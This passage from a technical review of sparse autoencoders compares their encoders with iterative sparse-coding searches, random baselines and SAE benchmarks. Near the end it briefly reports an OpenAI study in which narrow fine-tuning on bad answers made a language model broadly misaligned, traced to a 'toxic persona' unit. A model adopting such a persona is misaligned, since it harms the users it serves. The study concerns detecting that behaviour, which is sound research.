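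On 20,000 natural image patches, the predicted codes had a signal-to-noise ratio of only 3.1 decibels relative to exact sparse codes, meaning the error had about half the variance of the exact codes. Training an encoder separately on the exact codes gave almost the same ratio, 3.2 decibels. Yet the predicted codes led to better object recognition than the exact codes at the same measured sparsity, and they were over 100 times faster to compute.

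The exact codes were more accurate but less stable. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues applied both methods to patches from a video and counted how often each unit changed between positive, zero and negative from one frame to the next. Units in the exact codes changed more often, although the images changed slowly. This resembles the instability that Chaudhry and colleagues later described for overlapping vectors.

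Two years later, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun gave the encoder more than one pass. They started from a standard sparse coding algorithm called ISTA, in which each round has the form

f_new = h(Ax + Sf)

where h is a soft threshold, A = ηW_dᵀ, S = I − ηW_dᵀW_d, and η is a step size. If two dictionary vectors overlap, the corresponding entry of S is negative, so an active unit suppresses units with similar vectors. ISTA may need many rounds. Gregor and LeCun's version, LISTA (learned ISTA), runs a small fixed number of rounds and learns A, S and the thresholds from examples of exact codes.

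When f starts at zero, the first round is h(Ax). For codes without negative values, h is a ReLU with a negative bias, as in an SAE encoder. An SAE encoder therefore performs one round of LISTA and omits the suppression between units.

A second round is enough to fix the three-vector example. For an input (x₁, x₂), let the first round compute

- f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 4x₂/3)
- f₂ = ReLU(x₂/0.6)
- f₃ = ReLU(x₂ − 3x₁/4)

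Units 1 and 3 are already exact. Unit 2 is correct on multiples of d₁ and d₂, but on s·d₃ its activation is s/0.6 when it should be zero. In the second round its activation becomes ReLU((x₂ − f₃)/0.6), which subtracts the part of the input that unit 3 accounts for. This equals s on s·d₂ and zero on multiples of d₁ and d₃. O'Neill and colleagues likewise note that their theorem does not apply to LISTA or to encoders with several layers. But Gregor and LeCun assumed that the dictionary was known, while interpretability researchers have to learn one.

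### Searching at test time

In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, publishing as the GDM Mech Interp Team, kept the dictionary of a trained SAE but replaced its encoder with a search for each code at test time. They called this inference-time optimization.

Their search belongs to a family of algorithms that began with matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993. Matching pursuit starts with the whole input as the residual. It picks the dictionary vector with the largest inner product with the residual, records that inner product as the activation, subtracts the scaled vector from the residual, and repeats. It never revises earlier activations. Orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes all the activations after each choice by solving a least-squares problem for the vectors chosen so far.

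Suppose that a = (1, 0) has strength 2 and b = (0.6, 0.8) has strength 1, so that the input is (2.6, 0.8):

| Method | Activation of a | Activation of b | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, with dictionary vectors as encoder weights | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.66 |
| Matching pursuit | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 2 | 1 | 0 |

TopK counts the overlap twice, because each inner product includes part of the other feature. Matching pursuit counts it once and assigns it to a, and the least-squares step then divides it correctly between the two features. A trained encoder could reduce TopK's error by using different weights, but by the rank argument, no single set of weights is correct for every combination of features in an overcomplete dictionary.

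Exact least squares is slow on the chips used for language models, so the DeepMind team used gradient pursuit, which replaces the least-squares solution with a single gradient step on the chosen activations and needs only matrix multiplications. They also changed the algorithm to keep activations positive. Gradient pursuit did better than keeping the encoder's k largest units and refitting their strengths, so some of the gain came from choosing different units.

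One result concerned the dictionary more than the encoder. A dictionary trained with about 100 active units per token reconstructed better with 20 active units at test time than a dictionary trained with 20. Keeping only the ordinary encoder's largest activations led to a similar conclusion. This agrees with Coates and Ng's observation about classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that dictionaries trained with too few active units learned mixed features, which may explain the result.

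The team warned that its comparison may have favored gradient pursuit. The method tends to activate a unit strongly or not at all, so it avoids the barely active units that inflate an ordinary SAE's L0. The team did not recommend replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit until someone had studied more closely whether people could interpret the results, but it thought the method could be useful for comparing dictionaries without depending on their encoders.

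### Synthetic codes and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data, where they knew the correct codes. Most of their experiments used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored codes by the average correlation between the true activations and those of the best-matching units.

In the cleanest test, they trained encoders directly on the correct codes, so the quality of the dictionary could not affect the result. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the correct dictionary but not the codes, searching for codes at test time gave the highest score. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the others on the codes and learned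 a better dictionary than the SAE. Its advantage on the codes shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models.

They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 vectors on one layer of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens. The three methods were an ordinary SAE, an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer (an MLP encoder), and sparse coding with 100 search steps per batch. They scored units much as Cunningham and colleagues had, but GPT-4o used each description to predict only whether the unit would be active on further examples, not how strongly. These predictions were graded by F1 score, which is high only if they include most of the real activations and few false ones.

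| Method | Reconstruction error | Average L0 | Dead units | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

This is evidence that a stronger encoder does not necessarily make units harder to describe. It is weak evidence about sparse coding, because O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned that method. They attribute its lower score to poor training. None of its activations were exactly zero, so its L0 depends on their chosen cutoff of 0.00001. On synthetic data, an established sparse coding algorithm did much better than their own simple version. The methods in the table also differ in sparsity.

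The MLP encoder's high score is harder to interpret. It had about 11 times as many weights as the SAE's encoder, and O'Neill and colleagues say its advantage needs further investigation. Their examples of its units include one for "than" in comparisons and one for "to" before a verb. If the MLP encoder tends to produce more units for single words, that would make its units easier to describe without bringing them closer to the features GPT-2 uses.

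### Building the search into training

Inference-time optimization uses a dictionary that was trained with a different encoder. Two papers from 2025 put matching pursuit into the SAE, so training adapts the dictionary to the search. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), matching pursuit can find the right units even when dictionary vectors overlap heavily, provided the strong overlaps are confined to small groups. This requirement is more realistic than the one-pass condition, which a single pair of similar vectors violates.

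*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that this kind of SAE recovered hierarchically organized features that standard SAEs missed. Each new vector only has to match what the earlier ones left unexplained, so a general concept can come first and a more specific one can account for part of the remainder. The search can also stop after a different number of steps for each input, which gives the flexible L0 that BatchTopK was designed to provide.

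Matching pursuit is greedy, however, and an early mistake can be permanent. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the first two are active at strength 1, so the input is (1, 1, 0). The input's inner product is 1 with each of the correct vectors but 4/3 with the third, so matching pursuit picks the wrong vector first. Even orthogonal matching pursuit then can't reconstruct the input exactly in two steps. Sparse coding with a small L1 penalty (λ = 0.02) comes much closer, giving the code (0.97, 0.97, 0.03), in which the wrong vector is almost inactive.

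Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) used no encoder in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. They built the dictionary from language-model activations, adding those that matching pursuit represented worst with the existing vectors. Building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1 per cent of the time needed to train an SAE. K-SVD and resampling use nearly the same rule to replace unused vectors.

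A more recent measurement of the gap comes from Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper on saving storage. Each dictionary vector in an expander SAE has only d nonzero entries, in positions fixed before training. On Pythia-70m, replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the reconstruction error by 15 to 25 per cent at every setting tested. On two larger models, Mendoza-Smith measured loss recovered, with 64 active units:

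| Model and dictionary | Trained encoder | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, expander, d = 7 | 82.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, expander, d = 102 | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dense, 816 vectors | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, expander, d = 7 | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, expander, d = 102 | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, dense, 816 vectors | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The small gains for the dense dictionaries don't show that ordinary SAEs have a small amortization gap. To match the number of stored values, Mendoza-Smith reduced these dictionaries to 816 vectors in 2,048 dimensions. With fewer vectors than dimensions, the rank argument doesn't apply, and one pass can in principle be exact. The expander dictionaries had 16,384 vectors. They also shared their weights with the encoder, which restricts the encoder further, and the Pythia SAEs were trained on only 200,000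 tokens. Some of the gap may therefore come from shared weights or short training rather than from the limit that O'Neill and colleagues proved.

The search was also slow. Orthogonal matching pursuit processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with about 1.8 million for the trained encoder. Mendoza-Smith recommends the encoder for live use and the search for offline analysis.

### Whether a search can be too strong

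Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak encoder partly because an iterative search might find features that the language model can't use. They point out that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the model is certainly not doing it. An SAE encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

How well this argument works depends on how much computation follows the layer under study. In the three-vector example, neither an SAE unit nor a ReLU neuron in the next layer can isolate the middle feature, but two successive layers can, as the two rounds of LISTA did. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, in which the MLP activations pass through only a linear map before the model computes its output probabilities. The argument is reasonable for that model but weaker for an early layer of a deep model, where many attention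 and MLP blocks follow.

The NP-hardness of the exact problem doesn't rule out a model approximating the search. Matching pursuit finds an approximate solution, and each of its steps takes little compute. But finding 32 active units this way takes 32 sequential steps, and GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so the model can't be running that algorithm step by step.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder to one pass is too strict, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. They add that the MLP encoder's units were easier to describe. But those rounds happen before the activation, and the objection is about what later layers can read from it. A layer might also contain easily described information that no later layer uses. The F1 scores can't detect this because they don't test whether a feature affects the model's output.

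Loss recovered measures an effect on the model, but it doesn't show whether the individual activations in the code are correct either. Putting a better reconstruction back into the model usually improves its predictions, even if those activations are wrong. For example, putting back the original activation vector recovers 100 per cent of the loss without using a code.

A direct test would compare inputs that produce the same linear reading in one unit but different codes under a search. In the three-vector example, d₂ at strength 0.8, d₁ at strength 1 and d₃ at strength 4/3 all have an inner product of 0.8 with d₂. A researcher could find three dictionary vectors that overlap this way in a real model, add each to the same activation at the matching strength, and measure the known effect of the middle feature on the output. If adding one of the neighbors also produces that effect, the model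 is not separating the features, and a search that separates them is too strong. If only the middle feature produces it, the one-pass encoder is too weak. The test needs both neighbors because a purely linear reading can respond to the middle feature while giving zero for either neighbor alone. Repeating the test at different depths would show whether the model separates features better when more layers remain, as the three-vector example suggests it could.

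## Comparison with simple and random baselines

Loss recovered and F1 are hard to judge without knowing what a much simpler method would score. In 2011, three papers from Andrew Ng's group at Stanford compared trained image features with clustering, random samples and untrained networks. Interpretability researchers have run similar tests on SAEs since 2023. SAEs beat the baselines in the early tests, but often tied or lost once the baselines became stronger.

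### Clustering, random patches and untrained networks

In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) tested several learning methods in the same system. They cut photographs into 6-by-6-pixel patches, evened out brightness and contrast, and whitened the patches to remove correlations between pixels. Each method learned 1,600 features from these patches. To classify an image, the system computed the features at every position, summed them within each quarter of the image, and passed the resulting 6,400 numbers to a linear classifier.

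The simplest method was k-means, which divides the patches into clusters and represents each cluster by its center. In the usual "hard" encoding, the feature for the nearest center is 1 and the rest are 0. Coates and colleagues also tried a "triangle" encoding:

f_k = max(0, average distance to all centers − distance to center k)

If a patch lies at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 6 from four centers, the average is 3 and the features are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Each feature works much like a ReLU unit with a bias that changes from patch to patch.

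| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on NORB |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, triangle encoding | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| k-means, hard encoding | 68.6% | 96.9% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, changing the encoding of the k-means features changed accuracy by 9.3 points, about twice the gap between triangle k-means and the SAE. Computing features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered it by at least 3 points. The methods nearly tied on NORB, and Coates and colleagues attributed the results more to the system's structure than to the learning algorithm. Their SAE was of an older type, with sigmoid units and a penalty on average activity, so the results don't carry over directly to the SAEs of 2023.

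K-means trained on whitened patches also learned sharply localized features that looked much like those of the SAE and the Boltzmann machine. Features that look right to a person can therefore come from quite different algorithms.

In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) separated the dictionary from the encoder and tried many combinations of the two. They filled one dictionary with random image patches and another with random noise, and used no optimization for either. One encoder applied a soft threshold to a patch's inner products with the dictionary vectors, using the same cutoff for every unit. It recorded strong negative inner products as separate features.

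| Dictionary | Soft threshold | Sparse coding as encoder | Orthogonal matching pursuit, one active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 73.2% | 74.0% | 65.8% |
| Random patches | 78.1% | 76.6% | 70.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.7% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% | 70.8% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, ten active units | 79.4% | 79.0% | 70.7% |

In cross-validated accuracy on CIFAR-10, random patches with the soft-threshold encoder came within 1.3 points of the best trained dictionary and beat the one learned by the SAE. The choice of encoder mattered more, since allowing only one active unit lowered every dictionary's accuracy by several points. But random patches are samples of the data, so they already contain edges and areas of color. Noise, which contains nothing from the data, did clearly worse. Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary only has to cover the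 regions where the data lie.

The soft threshold did less well on Caltech 101, a dataset with only 30 training images per category. With a sparse coding dictionary, its accuracy was 67.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent when sparse coding was also the encoder. When Coates and Ng adjusted the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 features were nonzero, accuracy rose to 70.1 per cent. This method is close to the selection rule Makhzani and Frey published three years later, although a soft threshold also shrinks the values it keeps.

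An untrained network can also produce useful features. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) explains that some convolutional networks are selective for spatial frequency before any training. Even a filter of random numbers responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. If a network slides the filter across an image and pools the responses from neighboring positions, the result depends on whether those frequencies are present, but largely not on where they appear. Saxe and colleagues attribute "a surprising fraction" of the performance of some leading methods to the architecture alone, and they use random weights to compare architectures without training them.

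In these experiments, much of a good score came from the encoder, the number of features, or the way the system combined features across an image, rather than from the learning. Measuring what the learning adds requires a comparison that keeps those parts and removes the learning.

### The comparisons that SAEs won

The SAE papers of 2023 included baselines. Cunningham and colleagues compared their units with single neurons, random directions, principal components, and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. By their automated score, SAE units were clearly easier to describe in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth, and ICA scored nearly as well in the later layers. In an experiment on sentences that mention two people, they also needed to edit fewer SAE units than principal components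 to change the language model's answer.

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE units with neurons in a blinded test. The median neuron scored zero because the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE unit scored 12, which meant the annotator had a confident and specific hypothesis.

These results show that SAE units are easier to read than the obvious alternatives, but they don't show why. Principal component analysis and ICA can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions, and none of the alternatives had a trained sparse encoder. The SAE's advantage could therefore come from its sparsity, its number of units or its learned dictionary. Coates and Ng had avoided this problem by changing one part at a time.

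### Randomizing the language model

If an SAE describes what a language model has learned, it should find much less in a model with random weights. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer and training an SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting units responded to a single token. Others responded to odd selections of code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would.

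Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using automated scores. They trained TopK SAEs on four versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) left in place
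- the model as it was before its first training step

They also used a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token. The same word got a different vector each time, so nothing in the input identified it.

For 100 units from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of each unit and then judged whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the unit. The scores for trained and randomized models were close, and both were far above the control.

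The two studies can be reconciled. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a unit active on one token and 3 bits for a unit equally active on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in randomized models it tended to stay low. The SAEs on randomized models had mostly found units for single tokens, as Bricken and colleagues had also reported, and these units score well because they are easy to describe.

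It is also not a mistake for an SAE to find them. Suppose that an input is x = Dz, where z is sparse. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

so the same sparse code describes the output, with WD as the new dictionary. Text is sparse in this sense because each position holds one token out of many thousands, and a random network can pass that structure on. Heap and colleagues showed in a toy example that this can survive a small random network with ReLUs too, though they left open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or also add to it. The SAE is then correct about the activations. The error would be to infer from an interpretable unit that the language model learned the feature.

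Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the control had high entropy throughout even though its units meant nothing. A feature that reflects training should be both describable and more than a token detector, and neither measure is enough to establish both.

### Randomizing the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 units on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and compared each with three restricted versions:

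- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary vector can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and training can change only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

They then ran four common tests. Explained variance measures the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Automated interpretability is similar to the description test above. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a labelled concept, such as a text's sentiment, on the few units that best separate the examples. Causal editing replaces some unit activations for one word with those for another. For example, replacing some of the activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should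 make the language model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

The main comparison puts the baselines at 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, at 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and at 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all of this, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 make clear:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
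|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE only on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder only on editing. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, so differences that look small can be large relative to the available range. For example, with five units, the trained SAE misclassified about 15 per cent of examples and the soft-frozen one about 28 per cent.

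The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the region where some dictionary vector can move, with a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a vector doesn't have to match a feature exactly to represent part of it. Let u be a vector's starting direction and v a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. The vector

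d = 0.8u + 0.6v

satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In a completely random dictionary of this size, in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a feature would typically be only about 0.09. Training can therefore move a soft-frozen dictionary a long way toward real features. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31. Under that limit, causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-unit probing from 0.659 to 0.637, so most of the performance survived a stricter test, but not one that removed learning.

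A similar problem affects the interpretability result. Whether a unit is easy to describe depends on what text activates it, and the encoder determines that. Both frozen-decoder versions train the encoder freely. When the encoder's directions were random, only about 30 per cent of units scored above 0.7. The close scores show that a unit can be easy to describe without a meaningful dictionary vector, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use that vector to change the model's behavior. But they don't show that random activation patterns are as interpretable as learned ones.

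The frozen encoder's probing score is harder to dismiss, because its best single unit classified concepts with 64 per cent accuracy even though its directions stayed random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of random units will correlate with almost any concept. A unit found by searching a large SAE for the best match is therefore weaker evidence than a unit chosen in advance.

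An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, one baseline scored 0.485 even though its explained variance was zero and its probing was exactly at chance. The fully trained SAEs on that layer scored about 0.53, so they barely worked either, and near-ties there mean little. On the Gemma layer in the table, the scores are well above 0.5, so the tie is more informative.

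Across all models and designs, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines 30 times on each measure, using three random seeds per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-unit probing and 20 on causal editing. Training usually improved the scores, but less than one would expect if these tests measured whether an SAE had found the right features.

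They also consider the objection that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of units rather than single units. They argue that the five-unit probing results count against this, since the best baseline stayed within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained SAE. But in five of the six combinations of layer and SAE design, the gap was larger with five units than with one, as the objection predicts. Even if the objection is right, researchers label and edit units one at a time, which makes sense only if individual units are meaningful.

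### Planted features in a large dictionary

In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues repeated Conjecture's test with planted features, but at a more realistic ratio of 32 features per dimension instead of two. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave every SAE the correct number of units and the correct L0.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered almost none. BatchTopK had only three units with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a planted feature, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered between 7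 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Reconstruction can be good in this case because common features account for most of what the SAE has to reconstruct. The planted frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. An SAE that misses the rest loses little reconstruction accuracy, but the rare feature that a researcher is looking for may be among those it misses.

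Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on active latents per input leaves fewer alternative solutions. On Gemma, however, TopK's frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other designs, so its success with planted features may depend on the artificial data. The test is also unusually dense, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, while an L0 of 160 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is one for every 14. Earlier toy experiments had also produced good reconstructions from the wrong vectors, but this one did so even at the right L0.

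### Whether the benchmarks can rank SAEs

If random baselines score almost as well as trained SAEs, either training adds little or the tests are poor at detecting what it adds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the second possibility with SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which includes probing, automated interpretability and causal editing.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any change in the score was noise. The size of that noise determines how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can separate them with 95 per cent confidence:

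| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one unit, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one unit, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The gap of 0.029 between trained and frozen-decoder SAEs on one-unit probing is smaller than the minimum reliable difference for that test, though Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three seeds. The gap of 0.03 they found on interpretability is larger than the minimum for that test, so if their version of the test was similarly noisy, trained SAEs really are slightly more interpretable than the best baseline.

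A repeatable test can also measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 planted features and checked whether SAEs with better scores had more accurate dictionaries. For probing, they did, with a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 for planted features that the SAEs had room to represent, depending on the task and the number of units. But with 16 units, the test was too easy to separate good SAEs from better ones, because nearly every SAE classified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their dictionaries differed considerably in quality.

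Two other tests did much worse. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on examples where two attributes always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then removes the units most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. An artificial SAE with a perfect dictionary and perfect activations scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 units, better dictionaries tended to get worse scores, with a correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing units harms only the intended classifier. At its standard setting, the correlation between its scores and dictionary quality was near zero. On Gemma, SAEs' scores on both tests fell during training when the tests removed 500 units. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

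Even the tests that passed often failed to detect small differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and computed 34 scores for each trained SAE. Only seven scores differed between variants by more than the random variation between training runs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Many papers on SAE design report improvements of this size, and a researcher who runs such a comparison only once may pick the winner by chance.

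The best test, probing on 113 datasets, can distinguish quite different SAEs, and so can reconstruction error, but neither can establish that a unit is the feature the language model uses. The synthetic check can't include automated interpretability or causal editing because its data contains no language, and those tests come closest to measuring what interpretability researchers want to know.

### Replacing the SAE altogether

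Practical tasks avoid some of these difficulties because people care about the outcome, whatever the true features are. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues assembled the 113 datasets in 2025 to test whether SAEs help with classification. Their baseline was mainly logistic regression, which assigns a weight to every entry of the activation vector and needs no SAE.

An SAE computes its code from the activation vector, so the code can't contain information that the vector lacks. But a few meaningful units may generalize better than hundreds of arbitrary numbers when labels are scarce or wrong. This hope had a precedent in the work of Coates and Ng, who found that sparse coding and a soft threshold did equally well with many labelled images, but that sparse coding did better with few. On one dataset with 100 labelled images per category, sparse coding reached 59.0 per cent accuracy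 and the soft threshold 54.9 per cent.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with scarce data, wrong labels, and data that differed from the training examples. According to Chanin's summary, the probes did worse than plain logistic regression in all of these conditions. They did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The advantage from 2011 therefore did not reappear, though the 2011 work compared two encoders rather than a sparse code with the raw input.

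AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well methods detect concepts and how well they steer a language model, which means changing its activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. SAEs were worse at steering than asking for the concept in the prompt. They were worse at detecting concepts than the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

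In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes on activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes on SAE units did. This was also true for kinds of requests that were not in the training data. The team reduced its work on SAEs partly because of these results.

All three comparisons favor methods that receive labelled examples of the concept. If someone has those, the results give little reason to use an SAE. An SAE can still be useful to someone who doesn't yet know which concept to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI studied why training a language model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in general. They looked for SAE units whose activity changed with this training and found one associated with a "toxic persona". Changing that unit's activity altered the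 behavior. A linear probe could have detected the persona too, but only if someone had thought to collect examples of it. One success doesn't show how often this works, or rule out that clustering the activations would have found the same thing.

### Different targets

In both the 2011 papers and the later ones, removing the learning from part of a system lowered the score less than expected. Random features also worked better in both periods when they resembled the data. Coates and Ng's random patches did better than random noise, and Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder explained 57 per cent of the variance when its random vectors had the same covariance as the real activations, compared with 43 per cent when they did not. A large dictionary that roughly matched the data, together with a good encoder, was enough for much of the performance in both periods.

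However, the implications of a tie differ. Coates and colleagues wanted accuracy, so a tie meant k-means could fully replace the SAE, with less to train and tune.

A frozen decoder nearly matches a trained SAE on probing, but interpretability researchers can't use it as a replacement because its dictionary vectors are random and reveal nothing about how the language model represents a concept. The near-tie instead counts against probing as a test of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The older reasoning still applies when the goal is performance at probing, steering or detecting harmful requests, because the simpler method achieves it.

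One early result came closer to the goal of interpretability. Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, applied k-means and a second clustering method to unlabeled images and found features that responded to human faces, even when the faces were moved or enlarged. SAEs are supposed to discover concepts without labels in this way, and here a much simpler algorithm did it. This suggests that clustering a language model's activations would be a harder baseline than random directions. The same blinded raters could judge the clusters and the SAE units, and the comparison would count how many concepts each method finds that the other misses.

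## What interpretability researchers cited, used and found again

Each of the five problems had come up before, but similarity between two methods doesn't show whether the later researchers knew about the earlier work. Citations and acknowledgements give some evidence. Researchers used and credited some older work, and cited other work without using it. They also found some results independently, and credited the earlier version afterwards or not at all.

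A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know the earlier work. In 2023 a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post their work, complained that the inventors of causal scrubbing had not discussed closely related research by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Causal scrubbing is a way to test explanations of what a network computes. Its inventors replied that they had known this research well and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

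### From word embeddings to transformers

Between 2015 and 2022, researchers continued to study sparse codes by applying them to word embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meanings of words. Bricken and colleagues describe this work in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding to find linear structure in word embeddings, and Anant Subramanian and colleagues (2018) used a sparse autoencoder.

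Arora's group argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of one vector for each meaning, and that sparse coding can approximately recover those separate vectors. They called this superposition when they first posted the paper in 2016, six years before Elhage and colleagues published their toy models. Subramanian's group used a variant of Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder in language research six years before OpenAI applied the k-sparse idea to GPT-4.

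Bruno Olshausen, who published the 1996 paper on sparse coding with David Field, also co-authored a 2019 paper that applied dictionary learning to word embeddings. In 2021 he, Yann LeCun and two others applied it to the activations of a 12-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues cite both papers and thank Olshausen for detailed comments on their own paper. They describe the 2021 dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer vectors than the activations have dimensions, so an overcomplete dictionary for a transformer was still new.

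Other language researchers were also working on sparse representations. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research on language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of their field and list seven papers from 2018 to 2023. Interpretability researchers rediscovered specific results about how to train a sparse model and what goes wrong, but given this earlier work, they did not reinvent dictionary learning from scratch.

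### Older methods that researchers credited and used

TopK is the clearest case of reuse. Gao and colleagues took the selection rule from Makhzani and Frey and credited them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also took gradient pursuit from signal processing and adapted it to keep activations positive.

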